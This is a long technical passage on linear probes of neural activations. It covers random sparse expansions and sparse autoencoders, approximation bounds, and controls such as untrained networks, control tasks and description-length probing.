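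Probes fitted by least squares are not literally local averages, because the fit adjusts all the weights together and can make some of them very large. They are still nonlinear in x, as we can see from the number of active units that two inputs share, z(x) · z(x′). In the 8-unit code this is 2 for inputs in the same arc, 1 for inputs in neighbouring arcs and 0 otherwise. If the fit includes the usual penalty on squared weights, its prediction is a constant plus

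Σ_i a_i · z(x_i) · z(x)

where the x_i are the labelled examples and the a_i are numbers found by the fit. A method that predicts from similarities to examples in this way is called a kernel method, and it is as nonlinear as its measure of similarity. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) describes such a system for gas sensors. It sends the readings through a random matrix of zeros and ones and a k-winner-take-all step, which approximates a kernel whose shape depends on k. In the resulting codes, readings of the same gas lay closer together and readings of different gases were less correlated, much as one would expect from a nonlinear kernel classifier applied to the readings themselves.

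### Credit for a successful probe

Researchers usually favor linear probes because a more powerful probe could earn a good score through its own computation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns of this for probes that can approximate any function. A linear probe on a sufficiently wide random code can approximate any function of the layer that feeds the code, so the fact that it is linear does not show that it is simple.

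The number of units determines how complicated a function the probe can compute. For example, if a label alternates between +1 and −1 on successive 45° arcs, every cell of the 8-unit code contains equal amounts of both values, so no choice of weights produces any correlation with the label. With 64 units, the averaging readout gets the sign right everywhere except at the borders. A probe score on a code therefore means little without m and k.

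Suppose that a linear probe fails on a dense layer but succeeds after someone expands the layer into a wide sparse code. The success shows that the dense layer retains the information in some form, since no expansion could recover what the layer had discarded. But the expansion made that information linearly readable, so the success does not show that the network represented the concept all along. In the circle example, which involved no network, the expansion alone raised the probe's R² from 0 to 1.

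In the Othello model, a realistic case, linear probes read a stone's colour poorly because it is in effect the exclusive-or of the stone's owner and whose turn it is. A wide enough random expansion of the same layer might make the colour readable without changing how the model plays. The layer-specific definition from Lee and colleagues would require separate claims about the layer and its expansion.

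To find out how much the expansion contributes, a researcher can compare the probe on the code with nonlinear probes on the dense layer. If a nearest-neighbour classifier or a small neural network does as well on the dense activations, the code adds only a nonlinearity that the researcher could have put into the probe. On the circle, a nearest-neighbour classifier with enough examples can predict the exclusive-or directly from x, without the code.

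Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their codes came from sparse autoencoders, which learn a wide sparse code by training to reconstruct a layer's activations. For each task, they fitted linear probes to the units whose activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 units. On the dense activations, they ran ordinary logistic regression and four other methods, including nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

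Adding the probes on sparse codes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. The selection procedure picked one of them for only 14 of the 113 tasks. They also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. These codes are learned and the probes used only a few units, so the result does not carry over directly to random expansions. But it shows why a good score on a sparse code should be compared with the scores of strong methods on the dense layer. Without that comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues could have reported many accurate probes on sparse codes and credited the codes for information that ordinary methods could already extract.

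## Check whether the guarantee reaches the layer being probed

On the circle, where the input has two dimensions, 64 units were enough to read a smooth function accurately. The layers that people probe have tens to thousands of dimensions, and at those sizes Theorem 3's error bound is no better than the error of a constant guess. The theorem therefore does not prove that a real sparse layer makes every smooth property decodable. A linear probe may still work well on such a layer, but only measurement can show whether it does.

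### What the theorem assumes

The fly's code is one natural candidate for the theorem. Another is the sparse autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders that expand the 2,304 activations at one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 units. In one setting, about 160 units are active at a time. Neither code fully meets the theorem's assumptions:

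| Assumption | Fly | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Directions are random and ignore the data | Partly random, with about six inputs per cell | Learned |
| Inputs have length 1 | Roughly, after rescaling | Not required |
| Exactly the k largest units fire | Roughly the top 5% | Depends on the type |
| k is at least c_o(d log m + log 1/δ) | k = 100, d log m ≈ 380 | k = 160, d log m ≈ 25,800 |

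The proof fails at Lemma 2 when the directions are learned, but Lemma 1 still holds if every input switches on exactly k units. To apply Lemma 1 to a learned layer, a researcher could estimate the diameter of each cell directly by collecting inputs that switch on a given unit and measuring the distance between the two that are furthest apart. This will underestimate the diameter if the sample is small.

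A k-winner-take-all code discards the length of the input. But a sparse autoencoder adds a learned constant to each unit's weighted sum, so the input's length can affect which units fire. A probe might then be able to read the length, but the theorem would no longer apply.

A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of units active for each input, as the theorem requires. A BatchTopK autoencoder keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active units varies between inputs, and 160 is only the average.

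Finally, a hard yes-or-no label qualifies as a target only if a gap separates the two classes. If the gap has width g, Lemma 1 guarantees the right answer only when the cells are less than g/2 across. Random cells in a high-dimensional code are much larger than that.

### Real sizes in the bound

Leaving out the constant c_d, the short form of Theorem 3 limits the error to

λ · (4k/m)^(1/(d−1))

We can compare this number with the error from always guessing the same value. Two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart, so a λ-Lipschitz function on the sphere varies by at most 2λ. If we always guess the value halfway between its minimum and maximum, the error is at most λ. The bound is therefore informative only if the factor multiplying λ is well below 1.

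For the fly, the factor is 0.2^(1/49), or about 0.97. To bring it down to 0.5, m/k would have to be about 2 × 10^15 instead of 20. For the sparse autoencoder, the factor is about 0.998, and m/k would have to be a 694-digit number to bring it down to 0.5.

Even these factors are too favourable, because the short form of the bound holds only under the condition on k in the table's last row. The proof doesn't give a value for c_o. If c_o is 1, both codes fail the condition. The fly would pass only if c_o were below about 0.26. The longer form doesn't need this condition, and with c_o = 1 its factors are about 0.985 and 0.9998.

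The guarantee is even weaker once the constants are restored. Sinha and Tosh's formula for the diameter of a cell then gives 2.35 at the fly's sizes and 2.31 at the autoencoder's, although no two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart. The formula also requires a large k, so strictly it covers neither case. With d = 50, the formula gives a diameter below 2 only when m/k exceeds about 49,000.

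The cells are wide. In 50 dimensions, almost all of the sphere lies at close to a right angle from any given direction, so a unit that fires for the nearest 5% of inputs must fire for inputs up to about 77° away. With random directions and the autoencoder's sizes, the angle is about 87°. It is therefore misleading to picture the code as small patches here, although that picture was accurate for the circle.

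### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Real inputs rarely fill the whole space. If we mix two chemicals in varying proportions, the resulting odours trace out a curve in the fly's 50-dimensional input space. We might hope that the code then needs only enough units to cover the curve, so that the bound depends on the curve's dimension, d_o, instead of the input space's dimension, d.

Theorem 4 of Dasgupta and Tosh shows that winner-take-all with random directions does not have this advantage. Their example is a circle inside a d-dimensional sphere, with one active unit at a time. Most random directions are far from the circle, and some other direction is always closer to any given input, so most units never fire. For some λ-Lipschitz function on the circle, with probability at least ½ over the draw of directions, the worst error is at least

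c′_d · λ / (m^(1/(d−1)) · log m)

where c′_d depends only on d. Unlike the limit in Theorem 3, this one holds for every choice of weights, so fitting them by least squares cannot get around it.

A unit wins somewhere on the circle only if its direction, projected onto the circle's plane, is a corner of the outline around all the projected directions. With d = 50 and m = 2,000, about a dozen units meet this condition. They divide the circle into arcs of about 30° on average, and any readout is constant on each arc. The waste is less extreme with k = 100, the fly's number, because about a quarter of the units fire somewhere on the circle, each on an arc of about 70° on average.

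A small change to the sparsifying rule, which Dasgupta and Tosh call k-thresholding, helps a great deal. Each unit gets its own threshold, set so that the unit fires for a fraction k/m of the inputs. Whether a unit fires no longer depends on the other units, and every unit fires for some inputs. On the circle with k/m = 0.05, each unit fires on an 18° arc around the point closest to its direction, for any d.

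Theorem 8 extends this to other surfaces. It requires that the surface not bend too sharply or come too close to itself, that the data cover it almost evenly, and that the directions come from a normal distribution. With high probability the error is then at most

4λ · (k/(c_1 m))^(1/d_o)

Here c_1 describes how the data are spread. A ball of small radius r around any data point contains at least a fraction c_1 r^(d_o) of the data.

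The theorem still depends on the full dimension d. It also needs k ≥ c′_d ln(m/δ), where c′_d is a different constant that can grow exponentially with d, because the proof uses only units whose directions lie near the surface. For the circle in 50 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a trillion is near enough. This requirement comes from the proof, since every unit has a narrow cell on the circle and would be useful, including the units the proof leaves out.

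Theorem 8 also uses a slightly more powerful readout than a linear probe. It averages the weights of the active units, which means dividing by the number of active units. That number now varies from input to input, and a weighted sum cannot divide by a number that depends on the input.

Theorem 9 keeps winner-take-all and draws the directions from the surface that the data occupy. If the directions cover the surface well enough, then for large m the error is at most

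(8λ / c_o^(1/d_o)) · (2k/m + (d_o log(8m/k) + log(4/δ))/m)^(1/d_o)

In this formula, c_o measures how evenly the directions cover the surface and is unrelated to the c_o in Theorem 3. The bound does not depend on d, and k can be arbitrarily small.

The main factor in both theorems is (k/m)^(1/d_o):

| Code | k/m | d_o = 5 | d_o = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.0022 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

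These numbers are much lower than 0.97 and 0.998, but the constants still matter. If the surface is a five-dimensional sphere, c_1 is about 0.17, so the 0.29 becomes a bound of 1.7 in Theorem 8, which is still worse than a constant guess. The main gain is that the bound improves faster as m/k grows. Halving it takes 32 times the m/k with d_o = 5 and 1,024 times with d_o = 10. For the five-dimensional sphere, the bound would fall below λ at an m/k of about 6,000, while the autoencoder's m/k is 461.

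To apply either theorem to a real layer, a researcher would need to know d_o, which Asghari and colleagues point out is unknown in practice. Both theorems also require random directions. A trained autoencoder's directions depend on the data, so Theorem 9 fits better than Theorem 3, but training does not draw the directions independently from the data's surface.

### Bounds for classification and density

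Later work replaced the smooth target with other assumptions that fit some probing tasks better. Most probes predict categories, and Sinha requires only that the probability of a label, η(x), changes smoothly with the input. The labels themselves can be noisy. Suppose η satisfies |η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β, which is the Lipschitz condition when β = 1. If k is large enough, then with high probability over the directions, a classifier that averages labels over cells has an error rate that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

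2 · (√(m/(kn)) + 8L · (2k/m)^(β/(d−1)))

where n is the number of labelled examples. With the fly's sizes, 10,000 examples and β = 1, the first term contributes 0.09 and the second about 15L. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is empty unless the probability hardly varies over the sphere. The averages have enough data, but the cells are too wide.

A better proof could not fix this. With the best choice of m, the excess error falls as n^(−β/(2β+d−1)), which Sinha notes is the best possible rate for classifiers that estimate η and then pick the more likely label. For d = 50 and β = 1, the exponent is −1/51, so halving the excess error takes about 2 × 10^15 times as many examples. The class of all smooth functions of 50 variables is too large to learn, so a useful guarantee would have to assume more about the target.

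Sinha also proved classification versions of Theorems 4 and 8. The positive result, like Theorem 8, has a rate that depends on d_o, but that rate omits a constant that may grow exponentially with d. Its thresholds come from the data, so a researcher doesn't need to know them beforehand.

Sinha and Tosh also used their density estimate to locate the distribution's modes, the points where the density is higher than at all nearby points. The error in locating a mode falls roughly as n^(−1/(d+3)), which is again close to the best possible rate. These results also hold for data on a lower-dimensional part of the sphere, but the rates still depend on d. Their experiments used only two and three dimensions.

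Asghari and colleagues let k be a fixed fraction s of m, as it is in the fly and in many practical codes. The approximation term in their bound for trained classifiers is then proportional to

(s + (d log m + log(1/δ))/m)^(1/(2(d−1)))

As m grows, the second part of the bracket approaches zero but s remains, so the whole term never shrinks to zero. The term for limited data doesn't have to grow with m, so by this bound, widening the code at fixed sparsity doesn't necessarily require more examples.

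### Random Fourier features

A model with random directions needs far fewer units when the target suits those directions. Rahimi and Recht's random Fourier features also begin with random weighted sums of the input, but each unit outputs a cosine, cos(θ_j · x + b_j), and all the units stay active. The researcher first chooses a kernel K(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are, and then draws the θ's from the distribution that matches it. Dasgupta and Tosh point out that their own model differs mainly in not requiring a choice of kernel.

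*Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) explains what random features of this general kind can learn. Let φ(x) be the list of unit outputs. As the number of units m grows, φ(x) · φ(x′)/m approaches the kernel. To match the kernel within ε everywhere, m has to grow roughly in proportion to the input dimension and to 1/ε², which is much slower than the exponential growth in Theorem 3.

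The guarantee concerns the kernel, not the target. A wide layer behaves like a kernel method, so the target has to be close to a sum Σ a_i K(x_i, x) with coefficients a_i that are not too large. Otherwise, adding units only brings the layer closer to a kernel that is wrong for the task.

Harris gives an example of how wiring limits what a readout can compute. If each unit receives a single input, every readout has the form f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …. The inputs don't interact, so no readout can compute the exclusive-or of two inputs, however many units there are. With two inputs per unit, readouts can also compute functions of pairs. By this rule, a fly with six inputs per Kenyon cell would be limited to sums of functions of six inputs each. The limit may not carry over to sparse activity, which Harris did not study, because under winner-take-all whether a unit fires also depends on all the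 other units.

Expand-and-sparsify codes also have a kernel. *Online gas classification at the edge* writes the expected number of active units that two inputs share as k · K(x, x′). A researcher who suspects that a random code explains a probe's success can therefore ask which functions suit this kernel, since Theorem 3's worst-case bound doesn't identify those functions.

### What a code of the fly's size can read

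An empty upper bound does not rule out a large error, but the actual error may still be small. We can estimate it for inputs that cover the sphere evenly. Take d = 50, m = 2,000 and k = 100, and let the target be the first coordinate, x_1.

The averaging readout does poorly, with an R² of about 0.16. The inputs in a cell point only weakly in the unit's direction, so each weight is about 0.29 times the first coordinate of θ_j. Averaging over the active units shrinks the signal by the same factor again, so the prediction is about 0.08 x_1 plus a little noise. Multiplying all the weights by 11 raises R² to about 0.90, and least squares would do at least as well. A fitted probe can therefore read much more than the averaging readout, whose weights all the upper bounds above rely on.

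Rescaled averages predict more complicated targets less well. They reach an R² of about 0.3 for the product x_1·x_2, which a linear probe on the input cannot predict at all, but only about 0.01 for a product of three different coordinates.

A least-squares fit may improve on these numbers, but only up to a limit. The 19,600 products of three different coordinates are all uncorrelated with one another. Readouts of 2,000 units span at most 2,000 independent functions, so the best R² averaged over all these products is at most 2,000/19,600, or about 10%. This holds for any code with 2,000 units, random or learned. For the sparse autoencoder, there are already about 2.65 million products of two coordinates, so the average R² over them is at most 2.8%. Because all these products are smooth functions, a code of realistic size cannot make every smooth property decodable when the inputs fill the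 space. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, many of the products become correlated and the limit is looser.

Measurements on real data are more encouraging than the bounds. Sinha tested the averaging classifier on eight two-class datasets with between 2 and 20 input features, setting k to d log m. Its accuracy rose with m on all eight, and with large m it was comparable to that of nearest neighbours and random forests. The bound is too loose to predict these results. With 20 features and 100,000 units, for example, its second term is about 12L, which is usually far above any possible error rate. Asghari and colleagues fitted the weights instead of averaging, and found that at m = 256d random directions typically came within half a percentage point of learned ones.

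## Compare with untrained networks and meaningless labels

The theorems don't predict how well a probe on a real layer would score if the network were untrained, so a researcher has to measure this by running the same probe on an untrained network.

### How much evidence a score provides

The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio:

P(score | training made the property decodable) / P(score | it did not)

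Under Bayes' rule, the odds we should give the claim after seeing the score are the odds we gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, even a high score is no evidence for or against the claim.

Asghari and colleagues compared sparse layers with learned directions to layers with random ones. Learning raised accuracy by a median of 3.4 percentage points when the layer had as many units as inputs (m = d), but by only 0.13 points when m = 256d. To turn these gaps into likelihood ratios, suppose that trained layers average 85% at both widths and that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. (We made up the 85% and the 2 points for this example.) A researcher then finds a score of 85% or more:

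| | Narrow layer, m = d | Wide layer, m = 256d |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of random layers | 81.6% | 84.87% |
| Share of trained layers scoring 85% or more | 50% | 50% |
| Share of random layers scoring 85% or more | 4.5% | 47% |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 1.05 |
| Probability of the claim, starting from even odds | 92% | 51% |

The same score is good evidence of learning in the narrow layer but almost no evidence of it in the wide one. More data helps mainly where the gap is large. Averaging over five layers lowers the standard deviation to 0.9 points. An average of 85% or more then has a likelihood ratio of nearly 7,000 for the narrow layer but only 1.13 for the wide one.

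The same reasoning applies to evidence other than accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe findings that the vectors for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are nearly at right angles. This seemed to support a theory of how models represent concepts, until later work showed that even random concepts can be nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space.

A probe can score highly even when the network has not learned the property. The architecture may preserve the property from the input, a wide expansion may make it linearly readable, or the probe may have memorised the answers. Each possibility needs its own control.

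### Randomise the network, or only the expansion

When a probe reads a sparse code built on top of a network, the network and the expansion can be randomised separately. Resetting the network's weights tests whether training the network made the property decodable. Keeping the trained network and replacing only the expansion with random directions tests whether learning the expansion added anything. The random expansion should have the same m, k and sparsifying rule as the learned one.

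Suppose a probe scores 95% on a sparse autoencoder's code, 94% on a random expansion of the same trained layer, and 70% on a random expansion of that layer in an untrained network. Then the network's training accounts for 24 points and the autoencoder's training for one. A researcher who compared the autoencoder only with the untrained network might credit it with all 25 points, while one who compared it only with the random expansion of the trained layer might conclude that nothing had been learned.

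"Untrained" also needs a definition, because many controls in language research reset only part of the network and keep its trained word vectors. These controls measure the effect of training the later layers. They underestimate the effect of training as a whole if the word vectors already carry much of the property.

### Learned and random expansions on 121 tasks

Asghari and colleagues ran the expansion control on 73 classification and 48 regression tasks from OpenML, a public collection of mostly tabular datasets. For each dataset, they built a single sparse layer on the input features. With d input features, the layer had between d and 256d units, so a dataset with 20 features got between 20 and 5,120. They used validation data to choose k, the number of units active at once, and capped it at 10% of the layer.

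In the learned version, gradient descent fitted the directions and the readout together. In the random version, the directions stayed as drawn and gradient descent fitted only the readout. Both versions used the same data splits, and the table gives the median advantage of the learned one:

| Width m | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | Gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
| d | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| 2d | 3.1 | 0.15 |
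| 4d | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 8d | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 16d | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 64d | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 128d | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 256d | 0.13 | 0.002 |

The gain at m = d is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 8.2 points. At m = 256d the interval is 0 to 0.4 points, and an equivalence test ruled out a typical gain of 0.5 points or more.

The researchers also tried drawing the directions from the training inputs, much as Theorem 9 assumes. These directions did 0.9 to 1.6 points better than random ones up to m = 4d but worse from m = 64d onwards, probably because there were too few distinct inputs to draw from. At m = 256d, only about 12% of the layer's directions were distinct.

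This experiment is the closest we have to a measurement of how much the theorem matters in practice. The random version is nearly the model in Theorem 3, except mainly that it keeps the winners' values and fits the readout by gradient descent. The theorem's bound is too loose to be informative at these widths, but random directions still did almost as well as learned ones once the layer was wide enough.

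The 0.13 points may not apply directly to a language model, because the inputs were tables whose columns are often informative on their own and the comparison involved only one layer. Asghari and colleagues also put sparse layers into two deep architectures, but compared them with dense layers rather than random expansions. A deep network can learn features that no single expansion of its raw input would make readable at a practical width.

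The learned directions also had an advantage because they were trained on the same labels that were later scored. A probe usually tests a property for which the network had no labels, and learning may help less in that case. No version had a penalty on large weights, and small gaps can depend on such choices. For example, multiplying all the weighted sums in a learned layer by 16 raised its accuracy by a median of 1.0 point at m = 4d, even though this doesn't change which functions the layer and readout can compute.

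### Untrained networks that score as well as trained ones

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) applies linear probes to SynFlowNet, a network that builds candidate drug molecules from purchasable ingredients through known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded drug-likeness, a score computed from simpler chemical properties. The researchers fitted probes for eleven properties to the network's 256 activations for each of 32,054 molecules. They then repeated this on a network with the same architecture but all its weights random.

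The untrained network's R² was within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, which training had explicitly rewarded, R² was 0.586 with training and 0.581 without. The untrained network did slightly better on molecular size and weight.

All eleven properties follow from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input. A linear probe on standard chemical descriptors, with no network, reached an R² of 0.612 for drug-likeness. When the researchers split the data so that test molecules had different core structures from training molecules, the probe's R² fell to 0.568, slightly below the trained network's score. They did not run the untrained network on this split, so the trained network's advantage may have nothing to do with training.

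The untrained control used only one set of random weights, so the variation that A S and colleagues report comes from different data splits, not different networks. This is unlikely to matter for drug-likeness, where the gap is so small. Only the trained network can generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could make, so training did teach it something, but linear probes for these properties do not detect it.

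The same paper shows why an expansion needs its own control. The R² for drug-likeness was 0.033 higher on a sparse autoencoder's 1,024-unit code than on the 256 activations, a gain about as large as the largest one from training the network. The paper does not include a test of a random expansion of the same activations, so the extra width alone might explain the gain.

Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that probes could identify words' parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network as from a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, repeated the comparison with ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence it appears in. Linear probes for part of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

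On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the corresponding scores were 89.7%, 84.5% and 79.9%. Most words have the same part of speech wherever they appear, so the word vectors are nearly enough for tagging, but finding what a word depends on requires the rest of the sentence. Researchers have since also used untrained vision models and transformers as controls.

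### Labels with no meaning

A probe can also score well by memorising. If "dog" is always a noun, the probe only has to recognise "dog" and recall its tag, so its success shows little about grammar. Hewitt and Liang measured this with what they call a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the 45 real ones in their usual proportions, and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

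| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one. But even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right, so a linear probe can also memorise. Using fewer hidden units, penalising large weights and training on fewer examples could each raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

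Probes for parts of speech were almost equally accurate on ELMo's second layer and on the untrained network, but their selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity and more on something the network learned. This inference is plausible but indirect, because 10.5 of the 10.8 points between the two come from the second layer's lower score on random tags and only 0.3 from its higher score on real ones.

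*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related criticism. It tested a probe that prompts a language model for the answer. This probe got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption behind selectivity that only the probe can learn random tags. The activations also contain word identity, so a layer that preserves it well can score low on selectivity.

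*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Even if that is right, high selectivity doesn't show that the network learned the property in training, because the linear probe on the untrained network had a selectivity of more than 20. Probing studies therefore need both an untrained control and a control task.

How the labels are randomised also matters. A S and colleagues shuffled their labels across molecules, found that the probes fell to chance, and concluded that the real scores did not come from memorisation. But after shuffling, a test molecule's label is unrelated to anything in the training data, so even a probe that memorised every training example would score at chance. This control can reveal a mistake in the data handling, but not how much a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang's random tags can measure memorisation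 because the same words appear in training and test sentences.

Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed internal states from two language models' written reasoning to predict which states would work when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the shuffled control. The average gap was about 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

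A linear probe on a random sparse code may predict a property well just because the property varies smoothly with the input. A suitable control label could be a meaningless function that is about as smooth, such as the input's distance from a randomly chosen point, scaled to have the same variance as the property. If the probe predicts this distance equally well, its success on the real property doesn't show that the code represents that property in particular.

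### The information-theoretic objection

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Pimentel and colleagues, rejects the idea that a probe might have "just learned the task". For a probe q that predicts labels T from activations R, the expected loss is

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels before looking at the activations, and I(T; R) is the mutual information between labels and activations. The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative, so no probe can have an expected loss below H(T) − I(T; R). A low loss on new data always shows that the information was in the activations. To estimate that information, we should use the most accurate probe we can find, since it gives the tightest estimate.

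Pimentel and colleagues change the activations instead of the labels. They replace R with a function c(R) that keeps only part of its information, such as the identity of the word, and call the lost information the "gain". They tested part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, and their information estimates were higher for BERT than for the word-identity control in only five.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equation to defend the original distinction. The loss can be low because I(T; R) is high or because the probe fits well, and the equation has a separate term for each. They also showed that if selectivity and gain both use this loss, they differ only by constants under ideal randomisation.

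Their experiments support this less well than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. They call the agreement high because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gave equally low correlations. The two criteria would often pick different probes.

As Pimentel and colleagues argue, a good score on new data proves the information is there. But measuring mutual information can't show what training did, because an untrained network that gives every sentence its own set of vectors preserves as much information as a trained one. Training can change how easy the information is to read, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a more formal definition of that ease. The usable information of Xu and colleagues is one such definition. Another option is to count how many examples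 the predictor needs.

### The cost of reading a wide code

A linear probe on m units has m weights to fit. With a sparse autoencoder of 73,728 units and 10,000 labelled inputs, there are about seven weights per example. If the examples' codes are linearly independent, the probe can fit any labels perfectly on the training data, including random ones. Only the score on new inputs is informative, and it depends on the number of training examples.

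Suppose a yes-or-no property, with both answers equally common, is perfectly readable from either of two codes. In the first, one unit fires for "yes" and another for "no". In the second, each of 64 units fires for a different 1/64 of the inputs, and the inputs that activate a given unit all have the same answer. A learner remembers the answer for every unit it has seen and otherwise guesses. With the first code, it is almost always perfect after ten examples. With the second, its expected accuracy is about 82% after 64 examples and 98% after 200. Both codes reach the same accuracy with enough examples, so only the number of examples needed distinguishes them.

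Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this cost into a score. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block of t_1 labels without any compression. Both sides fit the same probe to it and use the probe's predictions to compress the next block, then refit on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels, the total is

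L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where p_i is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. A probe that predicts well after few examples makes the later blocks cheap. In the illustration, each guess costs one bit and each remembered answer costs nothing, so the first code needs 2 bits in total and the second needs 64. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version called prequential coding, in which the probe is refitted after every single label.

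Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo and to a version with random weights above its word vectors. Probes tagged parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy on the trained network and 95.7% on the random one. Encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained network and 294,000 with the random one, about 50% more.

In their experiment with random tags, a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's word vectors was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the real tags in only two, whereas the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

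A second method directly penalises the complexity of the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the probe on ELMo's first layer shrank to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. The two methods agreed closely. This explains why earlier researchers could separate trained from untrained networks by using fewer examples or smaller probes, since both restrictions make it harder to read a property that requires many examples or a large probe.

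For wide codes, description length is more informative than final accuracy. If a random expansion matches a learned one with 100,000 labelled examples, but needs ten times as many examples as the learned one to reach 90% accuracy, learning has made the property easier to read. But a short description length doesn't by itself show that training was responsible, so it still needs an untrained control.

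### Running the comparison

A researcher who wants to claim that training made a property decodable can proceed as follows:

1. Build the control with the same architecture, preprocessing, width, k and sparsifying rule as the trained system. Say which weights are random, and in particular whether the input embeddings are.
2. Draw several sets of random weights. Repeating the data split with a single random network doesn't show how much random networks differ. If possible, train several networks too.
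3. Tune the penalty on the probe's weights separately for each version, on validation data. If the random network's activations are ten times smaller, its probe needs weights ten times larger, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 100 times heavier. Control labels deserve their own tuning as well. The chain-of-thought study reused the penalty chosen for the real labels, which may have put its control probes at a disadvantage.
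4. Score all versions on the same held-out inputs, and keep near-duplicates of the training inputs out of the test set.
5. Repeat the comparison with different numbers of labelled examples, and add a control label that matches the most likely shortcut.
6. Report the gap between trained and untrained versions with its uncertainty, next to the scores themselves.

Gaps in accuracy can look deceptively small near 100%. Voita and Titov's 97.8% and 95.7% are only 2.1 points apart, but the trained network's probe makes about half as many errors. Also reporting error rates or description lengths avoids this problem.

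A gap may fail to reach statistical significance only because the experiment was too small. To claim that training made no practical difference, a researcher should choose in advance the largest gap that would be negligible and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Asghari and colleagues did this with margins of one accuracy point for classification and 0.02 for R².

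## Test how the activations are organised and whether the probe transfers

An untrained control can show that training made a property decodable, but not that the property organises the activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, proposes three further tests: reverse R², spectral concentration and transfer to new conditions.

### Linear world models and rich feature maps

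Let g be the list of r factors that generated an input, such as the positions of the objects in an image. Kutluozen and colleagues say that a network has a linear world model of these factors if its activations are nearly a weighted sum of them:

z = W g̃ + μ + e

Here g̃ contains the factors, transformed so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The constant μ is the average activation vector, and e is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with the factors. The average squared length of e must be at most σ² times the variance that the factors contribute. With σ² = 0.25, for example, the factors account for at least 80% of the variance in z.

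The other extreme is a rich feature map that merely admits a linear readout. Suppose the factors are an object's horizontal and vertical position, so their possible values form a square. A linear world model maps the square to a flat sheet in activation space. A rich feature map bends the sheet through many dimensions, but one linear projection of it still gives the original square. A linear probe recovers only that projection, so its success does not show whether the sheet is flat or bent.

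The paper's proposition on random features shows how easily a network can reach this second state. Suppose that each unit computes its own random function of the input, with outputs no larger than K, and that the units match some kernel on average. Let R measure how complicated the factors are for that kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear readout then recovers all r factors with a total mean squared error of at most ε, provided the number of units is at least

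r K² R² / (ε δ)

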